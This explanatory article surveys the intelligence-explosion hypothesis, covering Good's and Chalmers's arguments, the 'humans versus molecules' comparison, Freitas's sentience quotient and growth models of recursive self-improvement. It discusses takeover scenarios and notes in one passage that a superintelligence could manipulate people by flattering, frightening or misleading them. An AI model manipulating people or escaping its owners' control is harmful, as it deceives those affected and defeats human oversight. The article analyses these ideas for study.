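# The intelligence explosion and the claim that superintelligence would exceed humanity as humans exceed molecules

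## What is an intelligence explosion, and what exactly is being claimed?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each generation speeds up work on the next, and AI capability rises rapidly. Most accounts end in superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every area. The idea dates from around 1960, and for decades it circulated mainly among futurists, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers. Companies now pursue it openly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names several start-ups in the field, including one called Recursive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, discusses the step from artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level) to artificial superintelligence.

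AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The question is difficult partly because people use the same phrase for several claims. Some may mean only that AI will speed up AI research, while others may mean that within a few years machines will be so far beyond humanity that human plans no longer matter. Evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second.

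### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had served as a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, was not the first to expect machines to overtake people. Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reproduces. Good added a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and he called what would follow an "explosion". The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

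1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A designer that can improve on any human design can improve on that one, so the machine can design something better than itself.
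5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, to the successor's successor, and so on.
6. The intelligence of machines therefore "explodes" and leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the repetition in the fifth step is only implicit in Good's passage (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Many quotations leave out the condition Good attached to the sixth step, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

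Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises support only a series of machines, each better than the last, and only if each machine designs the better one it is able to design. The premises do not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so they would still hold if the improvements kept shrinking or took a century each. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date. He was more accurate about the technology. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems use artificial neural networks.

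### Four terms

Writers now call the loop in Good's argument recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with establishing the term's meaning in the 2000s as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve and not merely its performance at some task. A chess program that learns from its own games gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs, so its improvement isn't recursive.

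Recursive self-improvement can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can also run through a whole research organization of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper adds that AI's growing share of research does not by itself demonstrate such a loop. Ord uses the term more broadly. He includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which they do none, as well as loops that run away, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops that fizzle out. By his definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems help write the code for new AI systems, and an intelligence explosion is one of several outcomes it could lead to.

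The end point of an intelligence explosion would be superintelligence. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the subject with *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest", which excludes a chess program, however strong. The takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow according to its length. The fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries.

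"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (Vinge 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Other writers use the word loosely for any technological change too rapid to predict, or strictly for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Certain growth equations have this property, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such an equation all the way to infinity.

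### Chalmers's version

The most careful restatement of Good's reasoning is by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is far beyond human level: "say", he writes, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

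1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes from these premises that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers deliberately allows plenty of time, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a takeoff that Bostrom would class as slow.

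Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible, since better ways of conceiving children do not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people with a learning algorithm that yields human-level AI can then improve the algorithm or extend the training.

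The third premise is Good's, which Chalmers expresses mathematically. He supposes that the first AI+ exceeds its human makers by some ratio δ, and that each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase then takes at most 49 generations if δ is 1.1, a 10% improvement per generation, and at most seven if δ is 2.

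The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the ratio of each generation's intelligence to the last not shrinking. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names three ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above us, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that last case, every generation improves on its predecessor, as Good's argument requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

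Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible. His main example is the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person, which is small on any scale that includes mice. Yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a modest advantage in ability can have a large effect on what gets built, but it covers only one step, and the argument needs the effect to persist over dozens.

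Chalmers himself points out that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. For any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, because multiplying by a constant on the first scale is only adding a constant on the second. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree reasonably well with intuitive judgements of intelligence. The mouse comparison has the same weakness. Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance from mouse to human and marking the same distance above the human, and no premise of the argument implies that particular distance. The comparison is best read as an indication of how much "far beyond" is supposed to mean.

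Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not assume intelligence is a single quantity. It has three requirements. Some capacity, such as programming ability, must amplify itself, another capacity that people care about must rise along with it, and the systems must actually use the self-amplifying capacity. Chalmers considers the third requirement the most likely to fail, mainly because humans or their machines might choose not to continue.

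### Four claims in one

Critics take the idea apart in a similar way. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who rejects it, describes a chain that runs from accelerating growth, through machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators, to a world in which human fate depends on dealings with those machines. The strongest form of the claim, on which a superintelligence would stand to human civilization as humans stand to chemical molecules, needs every link. It divides into four parts:

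1. The loop accelerates: improvements in AI make further improvements come faster.
2. It does so quickly, within months or a few years and not over generations.
3. The ceiling lies far above humans.
4. The gap in ability becomes a gap in power over a whole civilization, and not just over one person.

Each part can be true while another is false. In an early essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky imagined artificial researchers who need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings would take only four years. If the first doubling took 40 years instead, each round would still take half as long as the last, but the series would take 80 years, and nothing dramatic would happen for the first 40. The first part is true in both cases, but the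 second is true only in Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's example also involves only speed. Chalmers says a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, since a mind can run faster without becoming more intelligent.

The third part can fail even when the first two hold. In noughts and crosses, for example, two careful players always draw. Yudkowsky notes in *Superintelligent* that a superintelligence could play the game perfectly but could not beat a competent human. A self-improving program might reach perfect play in a second, but however many accelerating rounds it went through, it would still only draw with a careful child. Science and engineering offer more room for improvement, but how much more is a separate question from how fast a system improves itself. The third part could also hold without the first two, if human engineers built minds far above their own over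 several centuries of steady work, with no acceleration.

The fourth part is the easiest to overlook, because the standard definitions mostly compare a machine with individuals. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses "any man", and Chalmers measures from the most intelligent human. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a much higher standard, requiring systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Civilizations use accumulated records, specialized trades and many workers to do things no individual can, such as building an airliner or running a vaccination campaign. A machine could therefore outperform every living person at every mental task and still fall short of what all of them achieve together.

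Those who expect ability to turn into power usually point to human history. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and he adds in his later book that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The comparison has force, but it is between species. A single human alone in the forest, without tools or help, has very little power over gorillas. Whether a superintelligence would resemble the lone human or the species depends on factors that a measure of intelligence leaves out, such as how many copies of it are running, what equipment it controls and whether rivals have something comparable. The first three parts of the claim could all be true and the fourth false if, for example, a system surpassed every programmer and mathematician alive but ran on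 servers that its owners could switch off, and three competitors had systems nearly as good.

Dividing the claim into parts also affects how confident a reader should be in the whole. Someone who gives the first part a 70% chance, and each later part a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the strong claim about a 24% chance.

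## What does the comparison with molecules say, and does it hold?

The comparison with molecules is the most extreme of several similar comparisons. In each, the writer names something far below humans and asks the reader to imagine a similar step up from humans. Chalmers chose a mouse. Vinge spoke in 1993 of "the lower animals". In a debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on an email list for futurists, he guessed that the change would be on the order of the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish". Other writers went lower. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, imagined beings as far beyond the best future computers as those computers would be beyond a Venus flytrap. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, went down to silicon atoms, and Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of intelligence into six epochs, starting with physics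 and chemistry.

Vinge gave a reason for his comparison. He wrote that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can try out a course of action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would make a similar advance over humans. Readers can examine this argument because Vinge identified an ability and explained what would change. The molecule comparison comes with no such reason, and it can mean at least three things. A superintelligence might have vastly more ability than humanity. It might differ from humanity in kind, as something with goals and a model of the world differs from something with neither. Or it might be on another level, as a whole is from its parts.

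### How much more ability?

As a statement about quantity, "as far above us as we are above molecules" means only "extremely far." A researcher can compare a mouse with a human by timing how quickly each learns a maze, but a molecule cannot learn a maze and scores zero on every test of ability. No multiple of zero equals the human score, so the comparison does not specify how far above us a superintelligence would be.

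Comparisons between living things are only somewhat better. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasts two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the village idiot to Einstein. In his own, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein sit close together near the left end, and the line continues to the right. The drawing illustrates his view that the human range is a small part of what is possible, but it has no units, so it can't show whether Einstein belongs close to the village idiot or far to the right of him.

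The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) doubts that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He argues that minds combine many types of cognition, and that a squirrel that remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years exceeds humans in one of them. A machine could still surpass people in every type at once, but on his view the size of its lead would differ from type to type.

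Freitas, who wrote about the possible minds of extraterrestrials, tried to supply the missing units. His "sentience quotient", or SQ, rates a brain by how much information it processes for its mass:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the processing rate in bits per second and M is the mass in kilograms, so each point on the scale is a factor of ten. A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second, which gives humans a score of about +13. Freitas set the top of the scale with a limit that H. Bremermann of the University of California at Berkeley derived from quantum mechanics. A brain of mass m contains energy mc², and Planck's constant, h, sets the least energy that can carry one bit in a given time. The maximum is therefore mc²/h bits per second, or about 10⁵⁰ per kilogram. For the bottom, Freitas imagined a single neuron that has the mass of the universe and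 takes the age of the universe to process one bit.

| Brain or machine | SQ |
|---|---|
| Slowest conceivable brain | −70 |
| Most plants | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | about +1 |
| Apple II, an early home computer | +5 |
| Cray-1, an early supercomputer | about +9 |
| Humans | +13 |
| Computer made of superconducting switches | +23 |
| Physical maximum | +50 |

Of these comparisons, Freitas's comes closest to a calculation. On his scale, humans are 15 points above plants and 37 points below the physical maximum, a gap about two and a half times as large. He doubted that messages could mean much across a gap of ten points or more, and likened a conversation between a human and a being at +50 to discussing Shakespeare with trees or rocks.

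However, the calculation divides by mass, so it measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Insects and mammals all score within a few points of humans, and Freitas remarks that humans, honeybees and rotifers (microscopic water animals) have brains of roughly equal efficiency. Because size drops out of the result, one neuron, one brain and all the brains of humanity together score the same +13, and SQ cannot express a gap between a superintelligence and a civilization. A single superconducting switch, which can only switch between states, scores +23, ten points above a person.

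The score also depends on which mass is used. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, divided by the mass of the whole body and got about 10 for humans, a thousandfold difference from the later figure.

A molecule has no SQ until someone decides what counts as processing. A nitrogen molecule in an ordinary room weighs about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ kg and collides with other molecules several billion times a second. If each collision counts as one bit, the molecule's SQ is about +35, 22 points above a human's. A collision is not information processing, because nothing uses the result. But this judgment depends on how a system is organized and what it does with information, and a count of bits per kilogram includes neither.

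Freitas acknowledged that SQ limits only the potential of a brain, and that a badly designed or very small brain with a high SQ "could still be very stupid". In his earlier book, he called a given SQ necessary but not sufficient for the kind of mind he associated with it. By his account, animals living ten million years ago already had an SQ of around 10, but none was conscious in the way humans are. If so, human minds emerged with little change in SQ.

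The scale also does not predict who can communicate with whom. Freitas describes attempts to communicate with primates and cetaceans as inordinately difficult, although they are at most a few points from humans. Programmers could give exact instructions to an Apple II, which is eight points below humans.

The scale does show that neurons are far from the physical limit on processing per kilogram. But extra processing helps only a system with a program that can use it. The programmer Hal Finney made this point in a debate with colleagues. He thought that if computers had billions of times humanity's computing power, their ability to solve problems might plausibly grow by a similar factor, provided that people could give them methods as powerful as human ones.

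### Goals and models

If the comparison is about a difference in kind, it implies that humans, compared with a superintelligence, would lack the sort of thing that molecules lack compared with humans. Molecules have no model of the world and no goals. Nothing inside a nitrogen molecule represents the open window it drifts through, and the molecule has no goal that the window could help or hinder.

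Kurzweil writes that atomic structures "store and represent discrete information", and DNA is a molecule that carries a great deal of it. But a DNA strand's sequence guides the building of an organism only inside a cell, where other machinery reads it, and any goals or models belong to the organism rather than to the DNA.

Humans have both. They model the world and one another, anticipate, bargain, keep records and form alliances. They would also have built the superintelligence, or at least the first machine in the series that led to it, and could have studied that machine and written down how it worked. Molecules took part in the origin of humans too, but they did not plan it or learn from it.

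The difference affects how one would predict or control people. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without following individual molecules. Some human behaviour is as regular in large groups as that of a gas, which is why insurers can estimate how many policyholders will die next year. But a gas doesn't react to the physicist's calculation, while bank customers who hear a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and so cause the failure. To predict a bank run, a superintelligence would have to take account of the customers' beliefs and desires, which molecules don't have.

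Finney's argument about insects shows that even when the gap is very large, the weaker side can still make some useful predictions. In *Singularity*, Finney (1998) examined the idea that a "posthuman" would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which suggests that people have no more hope of understanding such a mind than an insect has of understanding human society. Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, so their failure to understand people is not a fair test. A precise comparison has to replace understanding with something insects can do.

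Finney argued that an insect can act on a model of the world that evolution has built into it. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, and each of these behaviours relies on a rough picture of its surroundings. The butterfly can often use that picture to predict humans, though only in the terms the picture contains. It treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some of the humans who approach it mean to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do well alongside people without understanding why people do what they do. By the same reasoning, humans might predict some of what a superintelligence would do, at a level of detail they can handle, even if its mental life were far beyond them. Finney suggested that general principles of selection and evolution might supply such predictions.

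Yudkowsky expected superintelligent programs to be incomprehensible to humans, but he wrote that he "might even bet" that the behaviour people could observe would follow a few simple rules. His reason was that the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to him to have yes-or-no answers.

Finney's argument establishes that some prediction is possible, but it is weaker on how much that prediction would help. His examples are insects that thrive near people, and other insects have not. The Rocky Mountain locust once swarmed over the American West in vast numbers. Its instincts had not prepared it for farming, and it was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers ploughed and grazed the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Insects also evolved their useful reactions over very many generations, as individuals that reacted badly died. Humans facing a superintelligence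 for the first time would have no such history, although, unlike insects, they can reason about a danger before they meet it.

Finney's reply depends on a model whose predictions one could check, which humans plainly have and molecules do not. Replacing insects with molecules therefore exaggerates the comparison and also makes the reply impossible to apply.

A model of the world also brings a disadvantage, because anything with beliefs can come to hold false ones. A superintelligence could influence people with words alone, by flattering, frightening or misleading them. A chemist cannot do this to a molecule and needs heat, pressure or another chemical to affect it.

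There might still be some further kind of mind, as different from human consciousness as consciousness is from the reactions of a plant. Freitas suggested in *Xenology* that a new kind might emerge with every ten points of SQ. He illustrated such gaps with reading speeds. If a human reads a book a month, a tree would take 8,000 years to read one word, and a being ten points above humans would read 8,000 books a second. He named the supposed kinds, from "reactivity" and "consciousness" through "communality" to "universality", but he called the series arbitrary and said he chose six kinds mainly for convenience. The only step anyone has observed is from reactivity to consciousness, and by his own account an SQ of 10 was not enough to produce consciousness.

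A further kind of mind may still be possible, and whether humans could follow its thoughts is a separate question. But it would not exceed humanity as humans exceed molecules, because humans, unlike molecules, already have goals and models, even if such a mind would also have something more.

### Wholes and parts

Humans also exceed their own molecules as a whole exceeds its parts. A brain thinks, although none of its molecules do. Yudkowsky made this kind of comparison in his remark about silicon atoms, a reply to Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate. Sullivan argued that the brain is a general-purpose computer and can therefore understand any process a computer can carry out, if necessary by working through it with a pencil and a very large piece of paper.

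Yudkowsky imagined a process that no Turing machine (an idealized computer) with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could produce. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. With unlimited paper and time, a person could carry out every step of the process but could never hold the whole pattern in mind. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain would "no more understand the program it runs than silicon atoms understand a ...".

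In this thought experiment, the person does the hardware's job. The remark is about what a component knows of the whole it belongs to, not about how people would fare beside a superintelligence that ran on its own machines. Even in the thought experiment, the comparison holds only for understanding, because a person with a pencil, unlike a silicon atom, can stop work, make a deliberate mistake or demand to be paid.

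Sullivan thought that wholes of this kind already existed. Companies, markets and governments organize people into projects too large for any individual to grasp. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet firms produce both. A huge organization formed to put people on the Moon and dissolved once it became too expensive to maintain. In Sullivan's view, language, writing, money and law had already created superhuman beings, with people as their parts. Vinge took seriously a related idea called "Metaman", which he expected to involve a very gentle takeoff. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version had happened centuries ago.

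If companies and states count as superhuman, people have long been parts of something greater than themselves, but not in the way that molecules are parts of a person. Employees read their contracts, go on strike, resign and found rival firms. A company has to offer them something because they have goals of their own.

Kurzweil's six epochs extend the same idea to the history of the universe. They are physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the matter and energy of the universe. Kurzweil writes that each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next. Molecules belong to the first epoch and brains to the third, while present-day civilization belongs to the fourth and a universe full of intelligence to the sixth. Both gaps are two steps, which fits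 the molecule comparison, but the steps are not a fixed size, and their number depends on where Kurzweil chose to divide the history.

His scheme also puts humans, or what they have become, on the superior side of the comparison, because in the fifth epoch a combined "human-machine civilization" overcomes the limits of the brain. Vinge had compared such a change in 1998 to an embryo of a few cells growing into a child. The difference is enormous, but the embryo becomes the child rather than being surpassed by a separate being.

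A whole also depends on its parts, as humans depend on their molecules. If a superintelligence depended on civilization in the same way, it could not exist without people, which would give them a lot of power over it. The strong claim usually refers to the opposite case, in which machines design their successors and run the laboratories, factories and power stations without human help. People would then live alongside the superintelligence, perhaps with very little power, rather than as parts of it.

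## When would self-improvement run away?

The first part of the strong claim, that improvements in AI make further improvements come faster, is a claim about a rate of growth, and people have tried to put it into numbers since the 1980s. The simplest attempt is Yudkowsky's example, from 1996, of artificial researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

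Every doubling takes the researchers two years of work as they experience it, but the calendar time shrinks because researchers running on a computer twice as fast finish those two years of work in one calendar year. The example therefore assumes that the thousandth doubling takes no more work than the first, and that the researchers never have to wait for a factory, a delivery or an experiment.

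In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a mailing-list reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He wrote that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still considered the series pessimistic, because its researchers only got faster and never more intelligent.

Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so the cost would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. A steady budget would then buy more artificial computer scientists every year, and they would bring the cost down faster still.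 In his equations, any steady budget above zero produces an infinite number of them at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the capacity of the human computer science community, that date is 11.1 years away. With ten times the budget it is 4.6 years away, and with a tenth of the budget it is 21.5 years away.

Solomonoff did not expect growth to reach infinity. He wrote that when such a result appears in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

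### Returns on reinvestment

Both examples settle by assumption how hard the next improvement will be. Bostrom made the difficulty a separate term, in a formula from the fourth chapter of his book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists Bostrom's estimates of recalcitrance for different routes to greater intelligence. It is high for organizations, which spend enormous effort to become a couple of per cent more productive each year. It may be low for computer hardware, because a project can simply buy more. He found it hard to judge for AI algorithms.

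The formula is true by definition, so whether intelligence runs away depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change. Suppose that a system does all the work of improving itself, and that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If recalcitrance falls, the doubling time shrinks. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel, and intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year instead of exploding.

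Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply. Investors would put money into a system that had reached human level, and the system would eventually pass what he calls the crossover, the point after which its own actions drive most of its further improvement. He concluded that the takeoff would probably last between minutes and a few years.

*Superintelligence 6* reconstructs this argument in ten steps and doubts that it works, mainly because crossover could be a long way off. It gives the example of Google, whose staff might spend only 0.5% of their working time on searches. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Technically this is a feedback loop, but nobody would notice it. For the loop to matter, a project's products have to make up a large share of what the project itself uses.

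Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low because a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet or moving to much more hardware. The discussion under the guide adds the objection that its developers would probably have used these easy gains on the way to human level. That has largely happened. Companies train language models on much of the text on the internet and spend billions on hardware for systems that still fall short of people in some respects.

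Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the question in terms of investment. A system can use its thinking to get larger or faster hardware or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared them to the multiplication of neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942.

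In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not keep going without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round of multiplication would have been far shorter.

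Yudkowsky did not mean that an AI would behave like uranium, since an AI might look for ways around whatever was holding it back, which a reactor does not do with its control rods. He used k to separate three views of what reinvestment would do. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. He described a version in which a system that puts in work w gets back only the logarithm of w. With base-ten logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3 units. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return to only 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.

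In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its own output. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up without any single system getting far ahead of the others. An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky argued for an explosion partly by pointing out that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture or science in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could improve the machinery it thinks with.

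### A model on fixed hardware

Economists already had a model of research in which discoveries become harder to make, published by Charles Jones in 1995, and most recent work on the feedback loop adapts it. In the AI version, S stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given quantity of computing power. If S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. E is research effort. The growth rate of S is then

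k·E^λ·S^(−β)

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace (and has nothing to do with the k of the reactor).

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating or hindering one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises to compensate.

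While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company hires. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, E is proportional to S, because better software means more AI researchers. Replacing E with S in the formula, and letting k absorb the constant of proportion, gives a growth rate of

k·S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

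Writers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The threshold is r = 1. To see why, suppose AI researchers have just doubled the total amount of research ever done. Doubling the total again will take twice as much work. If r is 1, software efficiency has also doubled, so there are twice as many AI researchers to do that work, and the second doubling takes as long as the first. If r is 2, efficiency has doubled twice, so there are four times as many researchers and they finish in half the time. If r is 0.5, there are only about 1.4 times as many, and they need about 1.4 times as long.

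The table shows what happens to software efficiency if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 1 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, … | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years |
| −0.2 | below 1 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, … | 20 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. As in Yudkowsky's series, the times add up to a finite total, here about 93 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. The first thousandfold gain takes 69 of those months, the second 17 and the third about four.

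An AI workforce with an r of 0.8, as in the bottom row, would transform the field without running away. Growth would slow but never stop, and a thousandfold gain in 20 years is still large. Without the feedback, the same gain would take far longer. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, for example, a human research team of constant size would need 12 months for the first doubling, 24 for the second and 48 for the third, and more than a thousand years for the full thousandfold gain.

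r determines whether the doublings speed up, but not by how much. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and the doubling times add up to 93 months, as in the table. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but the gap between the exponents is half as large and the total is about 15 years. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ and β are equal.) A recent calculation uses an r of about 1 for AI software, which is on the boundary, so a small error in either exponent could change the predicted outcome.

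### How long one round takes

The model treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain in efficiency went straight back into research. In practice, developers must design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that these delays change the conditions for singular growth, in which capability would reach infinity at a finite date.

He calls the time taken by one round of the loop the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability at that date is finite. Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to fall towards zero.

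The time each round takes must also fall fast enough. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The times approach zero, but their sum has no limit. It passes ten years after roughly 12,000 rounds and keeps growing, so infinitely many rounds would never be complete. If the rounds instead take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, infinitely many of them take less than 20 months in total.

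Ord's theorem has two conditions for a singularity. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one, which he calls the boundlessness condition. The second is easy to meet, because adding the same small amount each generation is enough. Such steady improvement produces a singularity if the generations shorten fast enough. If they don't, making the improvements larger can't produce one.

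If the doubling times in Yudkowsky's series could not fall below three months, they would run 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then rise sixteenfold every year, and after ten years they would be more than 500 million times as fast. This is ordinary exponential growth rather than a singularity, but it is still too fast to reassure anyone living through it.

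Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming singular. Suppose that each round takes three months but squares capability, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. The doubling time shrinks from three months to six weeks, three weeks and eleven days, and keeps shrinking towards zero. Capability is still finite on every date, because each round still takes three months. Ord therefore warns against using doubling times to diagnose singular growth. For the same reason, if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential but would not imply that the measure would become infinite on some date.

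Even continuous models have a narrow version of this middle category. With a power law like the one above, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. But if the rate of improvement is proportional to A·log(A), where A is the level of capability, A grows as an exponential of an exponential and never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this could happen if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew. He later found that Kurzweil had already preferred this formula because it avoided infinite knowledge in a finite world. Once the model includes generation times, Ord expects this kind of growth by default whenever the size of each improvement grows faster than the level of capability.

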